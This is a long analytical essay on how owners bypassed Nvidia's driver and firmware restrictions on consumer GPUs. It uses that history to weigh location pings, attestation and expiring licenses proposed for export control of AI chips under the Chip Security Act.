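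This works only if the window is large enough to cover the card's memory and the computer lets one device address another directly, which weakens the isolation between devices. On older cards, signed firmware can make it harder to get a large enough window. The BIOS on RTX 20 cards would normally set one up, but it is signed, so owners can't modify it. Hobbyists who wanted large windows for gaming changed the motherboard's firmware instead, as TechSpot's *NvStrapsReBar* explains. That failed on GTX 10 cards because Nvidia's Windows driver restarted the computer when the window's size had changed.

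Several users have measured what P2P adds. In *Low performance when running over NVLink*, sheepymeh (2024) tried tiny corp's modules on RTX 3090s. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a modified open driver on the RTX 5090s with which they trained a language model at Tsinghua University. The third test, *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, comes from a forum for vLLM, a program that runs language models.

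| Cards | Without P2P (GB/s) | With P2P (GB/s) | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 15.80 | 50.20 | 3.2 times | sheepymeh |
| RTX 5090 | 14.75 | 27.34 | 1.9 times | Luo and colleagues |
| RTX 5090 | about 1.9 | about 14.1 | 7.4 times | *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* |

The tests used different machines and methods, so the results are mainly useful for comparison within each row. sheepymeh also found that the modified driver slowed cards joined by NVLink, Nvidia's faster direct connection.

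Faster transfers do not always make a model run much faster. In the vLLM test, P2P raised output by an average of 2.7% across nine workloads, with results ranging from a 1.9% loss to a 4.7% gain. Each workload was run only once, and an earlier repeated test on the same machine had shown a loss of 5 to 7%. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) reports a gain of 10 to 30% on two RTX 3090s, but its author had also tuned vLLM for those cards. The speeds in the post's table also imply a much bigger difference than the reported gain.

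Luo and colleagues used P2P as one of many ways to cut costs. They trained their best model on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments, using up to 96 consumer cards, for less than $6,900 in computing costs. Its performance came close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Consumer cards with a modified driver can therefore handle real training, though this model was far smaller than the leading ones.

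Without the modification, P2P was still unavailable on recent consumer cards in late 2025. *LLMQ* (2025) describes training software for such cards, which works around this on four RTX 4090s by keeping copies of the model's weights in main memory, so the cards need to exchange less data.

The modification was still working in 2026. Another developer, aikitoria, maintained a version that supported driver 590.48.01 in February, and the vLLM test used a similar one with driver 610.43.03. Nvidia's closed user-mode library still reported that the cards lacked P2P. This didn't stop the transfers, but vLLM checked the library and did not use P2P until the person who wrote the February post changed vLLM too. The vLLM tester also warned that using one of the cards for a display had previously corrupted transfers on that machine. The hardware can evidently do P2P, but that doesn't prove Nvidia was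 holding back a finished feature. The limit may partly reflect a decision not to test and support P2P on these cards.

### What the open modules leave closed

tiny corp could make its change in readable source code because Nvidia had begun publishing its kernel modules in May 2022. That was about two months after Lapsus$ demanded open drivers, but the demand probably wasn't the reason. Nvidia needed a suitable division of work between driver and firmware first. ADMIN Magazine credited the modules' readiness on Turing and Ampere data-center cards to the GPU System Processor (GSP), the processor on the card that runs signed firmware. The release also fell well short of the demand, since the user-mode libraries and the firmware stayed closed.

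TechPowerUp reported that driver work moved to the GSP for performance, because a processor on the card can reach the card's internals faster. The move also reduces what an owner can change. Before the move, someone with the source code could have edited every step of that work. With the GSP, the open module sends a request, and firmware that only Nvidia can sign carries it out.

The open modules depend closely on the GSP. According to NVIDIA's documentation, they can start the card more slowly than the closed modules do with GSP mode turned off, and can take longer to wake it from sleep because they have to restore the GSP's state.

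Publishing the modules let users edit only some of the limits. The kernel module controlled whether P2P was allowed, and tiny corp changed that code. Creating a virtual GPU also depends on the GSP's signed firmware, which editing the module can't change.

### What signing bought

Signed limits didn't always last longer than unsigned ones. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, and its owners waited about 18 months for P2P, although no signature protected that limit. Miners with LHR cards had most of their speed back in three months and all of it in a year. But they had far more reason to try, because mining paid every owner daily, while P2P mattered only to people with several expensive cards and a use for them. The LHR limit may therefore have been harder to remove, even though it was removed sooner.

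It is more useful to compare who did the work. One programmer or a few volunteers could patch the encoding library and keep the patch current. The LHR bypasses came from teams that made mining software as a business, and the first of them recovered only part of the speed. Signing probably kept casual attackers out, but anyone could still benefit from a bypass, because NiceHash's program removed the restriction automatically for whoever installed it.

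The vGPU limit on Ampere cards has lasted much longer than the LHR limit, and those cards appear to lack something vGPU needs. LHR cards had everything they needed to mine at full speed, and Nvidia wanted the same hardware to run games at full speed. The limiter had to distinguish mining from many permitted uses, and a valid signature couldn't make it better at detecting mining.

Signing also made the limit depend on Nvidia's own release process. The first limiter failed after 18 days because Nvidia signed the wrong driver, 470.05. No outside developer is known to have broken it before then. Nvidia could require a newer driver on cards it hadn't yet shipped, but owners of the earliest RTX 3060s could keep using 470.05 until Ethereum mining ended.

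## Which checks on AI chips would run in drivers or host software?

Nvidia's limits on consumer cards stopped owners from using features, whereas most of the checks now used or proposed for AI chips are meant to show someone else where a chip is. Exporters need a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to many countries. Smugglers can avoid the license requirement by having chips delivered to a permitted country, then moving them to China. To catch them, BIS or the seller has to know where a chip is long after the sale.

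The table shows what decides the outcome of each check and who sees the result, as of December 2026.

| Check | Status | What decides | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence: usage and location data | In use | Nothing automatic; a program on the owner's server supplies the data | The customer and Nvidia, and BIS in an audit |
| Fleet Intelligence: attestation | In use on Blackwell and newer chips | Nvidia's server, from evidence that the chip signs | The customer and Nvidia |
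| On-site inspection | In use; allowed by the Chip Security Act | An inspector | The exporter and BIS |
| Company certification | Allowed by the Act | The company that controls the chips | BIS |
| Location ping | Allowed by the Act | A remote server, from a reply sent by firmware or host software | The server's operator and BIS |
| Expiring license | Proposed | Firmware on the chip | The chip's owner, when the chip stops |

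### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free monitoring service for data-center GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Its main use is maintenance, since a company with thousands of GPUs wants to know which ones are overheating, sitting idle or about to fail.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server. This requires administrator rights, according to Nvidia's installation guide. The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory and errors (Nvidia, 2026). It also records how busy the rest of the server is and which driver software is installed. It sends all this to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what data it sends.

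The dashboard shows location as "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same physical or cloud location. The zones appear "as passed from the agent", according to Nvidia's documentation, and a machine whose agent passes none is shown as unassigned. The zone label therefore comes from the customer's own server. Nvidia can also roughly estimate the location itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software would use the time a machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and would be about as precise as other internet services. That is precise enough to suggest which country a machine is in, but not which building.

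The service has stronger evidence of a chip's identity. Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves to a remote party what it is and what software it is running. Nvidia describes the process in its release post:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its current state.
2. The GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device, which traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
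4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the card's startup firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence repeats this daily, or whenever the customer asks. The chip signs the evidence, the agent on the host only relays it, and Nvidia's server checks it. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia GPU with known firmware signed the evidence. It doesn't show where the GPU was, because the signature covers measurements of the chip, while the zone label comes from the agent.

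Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips can use the monitoring without attestation, but the dashboard then shows only what software on the host reports. This is a large gap because Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and the H200 is the chip that Washington still allows into China case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

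Nothing happens to a chip that fails a check or turns up in the wrong country. The agent is read-only, and Nvidia wrote in its first announcement that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs even if the service revealed them, although the data might help it work out how they were smuggled.

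### From optional tool to condition of supply

Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as opt-in. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (firms that specialize in renting out GPUs) based outside the US. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", so the customer would present the evidence to BIS during an audit.

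Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a modest number for a company that runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud. The new requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a foreign university or telephone company that runs its own GPUs, or a shell company that buys servers to resell them. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products were still there.

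Commercial pressure may lead firms to use the tool even when they don't have to. In November BIS began to require licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, who complained that honest customers now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said the company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval.

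The announcement was also a change in what Nvidia would say publicly. In October, Nvidia declined to answer directly when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could be used to prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). About six weeks later, Nvidia was describing the same tool as technology to combat smuggling, and by then it was under heavy scrutiny in Washington over how its chips had reached China.

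### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress may soon require some check of this kind. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives, according to *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for votes from the advocacy group FDD Action. Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

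On June 28, Huizenga (2026) proposed a further revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department one year to require that every covered product sent abroad be "secured by a chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department names.

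The word "mechanism" suggests a device, but the text defines it broadly enough to include people with clipboards. It lists four ways to comply:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another organization the department considers reliable
- location pings through a trusted server, using "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms"
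- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the certifications "attestations", but they are statements by companies, not cryptographic attestations. A US company that certifies its own chips must also show that it keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies, so some chips might need no new software under the law.

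If Commerce chooses a technical check, the text points it toward software and firmware. The first rules must use techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect. The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) These clauses do not prohibit such requirements, and the department keeps its other powers over exports. But with a one-year deadline and no mandate for new hardware, it will probably rely on what current chips and servers can already do.

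The bill's June text covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, so GeForce cards would be exempt. In March, Tom's Hardware described the bill as applying to high-end gaming GPUs too.

### Tampering and deadlines

The 2025 version of the bill required companies to report tampering, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, a machine-generated summary. Under the softer June 2026 text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. The duty would also cover evidence that someone has tried to disable, deceive or get around the mechanism.

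The department would also have to study how easily people could defeat each method, and estimate what it would cost to do so at scale. This is the question that the history of Nvidia's drivers raises, but the study isn't due until two years after the law takes effect, a year after the first requirements. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, the timetable would be roughly this:

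| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the methods Commerce plans to propose | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | September 2027 |
| Final rules and first requirements | December 2027 |
| First study of tampering and possible improvements | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if that study leads Commerce to require them | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected to deadlines of this length in the March version. Rehman acknowledges having no legal background, but two years is a long wait for a first look at tampering when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about that often. The bill also calls for "periodic" inspections but, as Rehman noted, doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, and an operator who knows the date can prepare.

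The wording also weakened between March and June. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and met two further conditions, with 30 days' notice to Congress.

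BIS would gain few people to read the results. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the committee's version, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. If that estimate is right, exporters and Nvidia would have to do most of the day-to-day monitoring, and BIS would handle the exceptions.

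### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act has not become law. If Congress passes it, it will probably do so as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the 2027 bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

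Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The best known of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators were expected to release the defense bill's text within days, and it could differ from Huizenga's June version.

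### How a ping limits distance

A server at a known place, which the bill calls a "trusted landmark server", can calculate a chip's maximum distance by timing its reply to a location ping. The chip doesn't need any data about its own location, although news reports often describe the ping as a chip signaling where it is.

The server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, and the signature shows which key produced it. The server measures the time between question and answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways. So for a round trip of one thousandth of a second (a millisecond), the chip can be at most this far away:

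300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

Suppose a landmark server stands in Singapore and a company must keep its chips in a data center nearby. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km, which rules out all of mainland China, so the chip passes. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

A slow reply proves much less. One that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes both the right data center and Shenzhen. The chip might have been diverted, or the network might have been busy. The server can try again and keep the fastest reply, since delays can only make a chip look farther away. If the fastest reply is still slow, someone has to investigate.

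In practice the circle overstates how far away the chip could be. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, and cables rarely run straight, so a chip 150 km away would take longer than a millisecond to answer. If the chip also takes 2 milliseconds to compute its signature and the server doesn't subtract them, the circle's radius grows by 300 km. A useful system therefore needs landmark servers fairly close to the data centers it checks. With several servers, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

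In this scheme, code on the landmark server makes the decision by comparing the delay with the limit. The chip's owner doesn't control that code the way GeForce owners controlled the library that counted their video encodes. But something on the owner's side has to hold the key and sign the reply. The bill allows this to be either firmware on the card or software on the host, which differ greatly in how well they can protect the key. Fleet Intelligence already has a channel between each server and Nvidia, and on Blackwell the chip can sign. Nvidia would still have to tie the chip's signature to the timing.

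According to Bot Mutiny, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, judged in September 2026 that pings were the most cost-effective of the bill's options. That is plausible, since a server can ping thousands of chips every day, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

### Licenses that run out

A ping can show that a chip may be in the wrong place, but an expiring license would stop the chip from working. In 2024, James Petrie, a researcher on computing and AI policy, described a version of this license that Nvidia could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

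The regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, signs a license that allows one particular chip a certain amount of use. Firmware on the chip verifies the signature with a public key it already holds, checks that the license is for this chip, and starts counting use. When the allowance runs out, the firmware disables the chip or makes it run very slowly until the owner supplies a new license. The owner can load the license from a file, so the chip never has to be online.

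Petrie's design needs three things from the hardware. The chip must run only firmware that its maker has signed. It must block a return to older signed versions, which would have no license check. And it needs memory that keeps its contents without power, or a used license would look new after every restart. According to Petrie, public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three.

Suppose a chip has a 90-day license and a smuggler moves it on day 30. The chip works for another 60 days, and then the smuggler needs a renewal. The issuer can refuse only if it knows or suspects that the chip has moved. An expiring license therefore works best with a ping or an inspection, which gives the issuer a reason to refuse.

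Shorter licenses would give smugglers less time to use the chips, but they would also cause more trouble for other users, because a data center whose renewal is late would lose the use of its chips. Nvidia's vGPU licenses pose a milder form of this risk, but driver code appears to enforce them, while Petrie's check would run in signed firmware.

In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster's planned bill would have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act included tracking but not the power to stop a chip from running.

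Foster now plans to return to the second idea. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring companies to have licenses to operate advanced GPUs. Each license would be verified before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That description would fit a check in the chip's firmware, in the driver or on a remote server, and the choice would greatly affect how the law works.

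### The case against a mandate

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison some people had made to the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, saying that feature is optional software the user controls.

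This is a strong argument against a remote off switch. It also applies to some extent to expiring licenses, since whoever held the signing key could shut down other people's data centers by withholding renewals. It is much weaker against a location ping, which can't stop a chip. Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce would not have to require kill switches, and it would have to prioritize limiting confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when considering stronger mechanisms.

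Nvidia also disputes that there is much diversion to prevent. In a statement to MIT Technology Review in October, it called the diversion that governments and journalists had found "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. The known cases don't refute this. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, cites an alleged plot to send 600 restricted chips to China, which is few compared with the 100,000 that Fleet Intelligence covers. But Nvidia's statement covers only known diversion, and nobody can say how much more there is without a routine way to check where chips are.

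The same article describes defendants in another case who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Supporters of the bill have a good point here, because an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can miss this kind of fraud, but a dummy server would not answer a request for a signed reply from each chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

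One lawmaker's memory of private talks is weak evidence, especially since he sponsors the bill. His account has become more believable now that Nvidia requires its customers to verify the location of their chips with its software, because the company can hardly maintain that this is infeasible. The association's other two adjectives are harder to dismiss, because Fleet Intelligence is about a year old and has mostly served customers who chose to install it and had no reason to deceive it.

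Supporters tend to argue from simpler comparisons. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Financial Times that Amazon can say where a package is at any time, and that powerful AI hardware should have a chain of custody at least as sophisticated. The comparison slightly overstates what chip tracking can do, because Amazon tracks packages while its own staff and contractors are carrying them, whereas chips are used in buildings that belong to someone else.

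The bill's sponsors justify it by the military value of the chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast said that the US needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga said in the same announcement that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. The softer reporting duty and the clauses on kill switches and hardware changes are the kind of provisions industry would have asked for. They make it more likely that any technical check will run on equipment that customers already own.

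## What do the driver patches predict for checks on AI chips?

Most of Nvidia's limits on consumer cards failed because owners controlled the software that enforced them. Owners of AI chips control the same layers of software, so the GeForce record is an imperfect guide to how a location or license check would fare. A smuggler has far more money at stake than someone with a home media server, but a server in another country can keep checking an AI chip, which never happened with GeForce cards.

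| Limit | What the check relied on | Who controlled that layer | What users changed | Work for each driver release | Outside check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video encoding cap | A session limit set in the user-mode library | The owner | The library | A new patch for nearly every release | None known | Nvidia raised it from 2 to 12; it still applies |
| vGPU, up to Turing | The card's model, as reported by the kernel module | The host's owner | The module and its replies | A new patch for each version | None known | The unlock still worked in 2025 |
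| vGPU, Ampere and later | Virtual functions on the card, perhaps locked by firmware | Nvidia | Nothing that worked | None | None known | Still in force |
| vGPU guest license | A license from a server | Whoever ran the server, often the customer | The server | An extra patch from release 18 | Only if Nvidia ran the server | Still in force, with tighter rules |
| GeForce passthrough | Signs of a hypervisor | The host's owner | What the hypervisor reported | None for years | None known | Nvidia dropped it in 2021 |
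| Mining limiter | Signs of mining, detected by signed code | Nvidia for the code, the owner for the workload | The mining program | Updates when Nvidia revised the limiter | None known | Full bypass on most models in May 2022; Nvidia removed it in October |
| P2P on the RTX 4090 | A rule in the kernel module | The owner | The module | Adapting the change to new drivers | None known | Still in force; the workaround works |

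There is no sign that anyone outside the machine looked for these changes, so users could experiment in private. If an altered library crashed, they restored the old one and tried again without Nvidia finding out. A remote server could record every failed attempt on an AI chip, which would make trial and error risky for anyone who wants to pass as an honest customer.

The guest license for vGPU comes closest to an exception, because the guest's driver gets it from a server. But Nvidia let customers host that server themselves, and some users ran a substitute instead. A server adds security only if someone other than the chip's owner runs it.

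### Decisions the owner can edit out

Judging by the GeForce cases, if a future driver slowed the chip down when it found no export license, someone would remove that check, and one altered driver would then work on every machine with the same software. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor a location ping makes this kind of decision on the customer's server. Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill might lead to a system that does, depending on where its check runs.

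Keeping a patch working would be easier for a smuggler than for a hobbyist. The encoding patch needed constant upkeep because its users ran many different driver versions. In the Ecosyste.ms listing, someone asked for a patch for driver 570.86.10, then changed the request to 570.86.15, apparently because Nvidia had already replaced the first version. A cluster operator can install one version on every server and keep it for years, so a single change may be enough.

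Rohlf (2024) likens controls on AI chips to the copy protection on films and music, and argues that defeating the controls must be extremely costly, with a cost that grows with the number of chips. A control with a general software flaw fails that test because the same attack works on every chip.

Some rough numbers show the difference. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. Now suppose, as an invented example, that engineers spend $2 million on an altered driver for 10,000 chips:

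$2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $200 per chip

That adds about half a percent to the price. If every chip instead needed $5,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $50 million, or 10% to 14% of the price. A buyer with no legal source of chips might still pay that, but would also need a laboratory that could treat thousands of chips without ruining many.

The prediction drawn from the GeForce record would be wrong if investigators repeatedly seized diverted chips that had run for a year or two under a check in host software alone, and found the check intact and still slowing the chips. The lack of a public patch wouldn't be evidence that the check had held, since smugglers have no reason to share their work on GitHub. Deliberate testing would give an earlier answer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a public prize for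 finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips.

### Information the host supplies

GeForce owners gave Nvidia's driver a false card model and a false hypervisor name. People who divert AI chips will probably supply false information too, wherever a check relies on unverified information from the host. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes this weakness in data-center hardware. It notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log, and that software with full rights on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the chip.

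EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses a chip's location from data that the server sends and from the delay in communication. The owner can alter the data but can't reduce the delay below a physical minimum, because no signal can travel from Shenzhen to Singapore faster than light. If Nvidia compares the two, a false location has to be consistent with a delay that the owner only partly controls.

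A Blackwell chip's identity is also harder to fake than a GeForce card's was. The chip signs its own report, so an invented identity would fail the check, and an attacker would need the key of a genuine chip.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and did so with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A national registry would be much harder, because the number of pairs a method could confuse grows from 4,950 for 100 chips to about 5 billion for 100,000. The fingerprints would also have to survive years of heat and wear.

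The first false reports should therefore appear in location labels, inventories and usage figures, and only later, if at all, in signatures. Investigators would disprove this prediction if they found extracted keys more often than false data from hosts.

### How long must signed firmware hold?

The mining limiter and the block on vGPU for Ampere cards suggest that a firmware check on an AI chip will outlast a similar check in the driver. The mining limiter failed because Nvidia signed the wrong driver and, later, because mining programs avoided detection. Nobody is known to have forged a signature for it. So a firmware license would probably fail because of a release mistake, a bug or information that the signature doesn't protect.

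*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents its design as only a partial solution. Existing chips with the right security features could support it within a year. Petrie expects some attacks to succeed, but they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

A follow-up, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledges that a skilled physical attack might need to defeat only one point in a firmware design. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each separately checking for permission to run. An attacker would then have to defeat blocks throughout the chip and repeat the work on every other chip.

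Firmware would have to resist bypass until such hardware arrived. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate security in 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that new AI chips would then take more time to replace the old ones. Nvidia's revised mining limiter lasted about 12 months before it was fully bypassed, which is shorter than the low end of CNAS's estimate.

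An expiring license should work better than the mining limiter did, because firmware only has to verify a signature and count, while the limiter had to distinguish mining from many permitted uses. A license also leaves users less room to recover performance gradually, since a chip may not run at all once its license expires. With the limiter, mining programs first raised cards from about half of their full speed to about 70%, and miners earned money at that rate while developers worked on recovering the rest.

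Owners can also refuse updates. A smuggler could keep firmware with a known flaw, just as miners could keep the driver Nvidia released by mistake. Rollback protection stops owners from returning to an older version but doesn't make them install a newer one. CNAS suggested a security module that would stop a chip from operating without up-to-date firmware. This would prevent smugglers from using old firmware, but honest customers would also have to install every update, including any that broke something.

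This prediction would be wrong if a firmware check on exported chips failed within months, or if attackers regularly forged Nvidia's signatures. It would be too pessimistic if the first version of the check went unbroken for the chips' whole working life.

### Will Nvidia keep the checks strict?

Nvidia relaxed limits when they got in the way of selling GeForce cards, and kept those that protected more expensive products. It dropped the passthrough block and raised the encoding cap, but still charges for vGPU. In a thread arche (2024) started on Emby's forum, one person wrote that the number of encodes should be unlimited, but that Nvidia then couldn't sell its "overpriced quadros".

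A location check protects no such product. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. If that profit were Nvidia's only concern, it would treat a strict check purely as a cost and loosen it as soon as customers complained or moved to a competitor.

But a check can also help chip makers sell. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable evidence of location could let companies keep selling to countries that Washington would otherwise restrict. New license requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore make this a practical concern. O'Gara and colleagues add that chip makers could use such mechanisms to enforce their own terms, for example against customers who connect gaming cards to train AI.

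Nvidia could end the passthrough block whenever it liked, but it couldn't drop a check that Congress required. It could still choose the mildest method that the Commerce Department accepts, or wait a long time before treating a failed ping as suspicious. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown research group, recommends that a third party certified by the export agency BIS run the ping servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

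We should therefore expect checks to stay strict where BIS rewards strictness with easier licenses, and to loosen where it doesn't. This prediction would be wrong if Nvidia cut off a large, profitable customer for failing a check when no government had asked it to and no license depended on it.

### When a chip stops answering

Most GeForce users only wanted to remove a restriction, so an encoding library that no longer enforced the cap gave them everything they wanted. A smuggler whose chip is checked by remote ping has to keep returning convincing replies for as long as the checks continue. Blocking the software doesn't produce those replies, and a chip that stops answering draws attention.

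Here is an invented example. A registry lists 10,000 exported chips. Smugglers have diverted 20 of them, and those 20 no longer answer. Another 180 are silent for innocent reasons, such as a network fault or a repair. Inspectors check all 200 silent chips and discover that 20 are missing:

20 ÷ 200 = 10%

If the inspectors had instead picked 200 of the 10,000 chips at random, they would have expected to find 200 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4 missing chips. Using the ping to choose which chips to inspect finds 50 times as many missing chips per inspection, even though nine out of ten silent chips are where they should be.

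The next table changes the assumptions.

| Situation | Diverted chips that are silent | Other silent chips | Inspections | Missing chips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Fewer network faults and repairs | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 15 of the diverted chips answer convincingly | 5 | 180 | 185 | 5 |
| No ping, random choice | | | 200 | 0.4 on average |

Even in the third row, where smugglers have defeated the ping for three-quarters of the diverted chips, inspections guided by the ping find about 14 times as many diverted chips as the same number of random inspections. But officials might take the answers from the other 15 diverted chips as proof that those chips were in place and stop looking for them, so some random inspections would still be necessary.

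An inspection in this example means checking one chip, and a single visit to a data center could cover hundreds. The workload could still be large, because at the same rates 2,000 out of 100,000 chips would be silent at any one time, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to add only ten people at BIS.

A chip's failure to answer a ping is also weaker evidence of smuggling before the chip is in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that pings provide limited information while chips are being shipped or stored in warehouses. It suggests using pings as an initial check, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. A chip that has never answered may be in a crate at the right data center or on its way to China, so a registry would need a deadline for each chip's first answer.

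The registry would also need to record who has each chip. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. CSET wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. Otherwise the seller could say that a chip that had stopped reporting was the buyer's responsibility.

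Fast detection matters because smugglers often use short-lived companies. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. An annual inspection might find only an empty office, while a ping that failed within days could give investigators time to question the people involved and stop the next shipment, though probably not to recover the missing chips.

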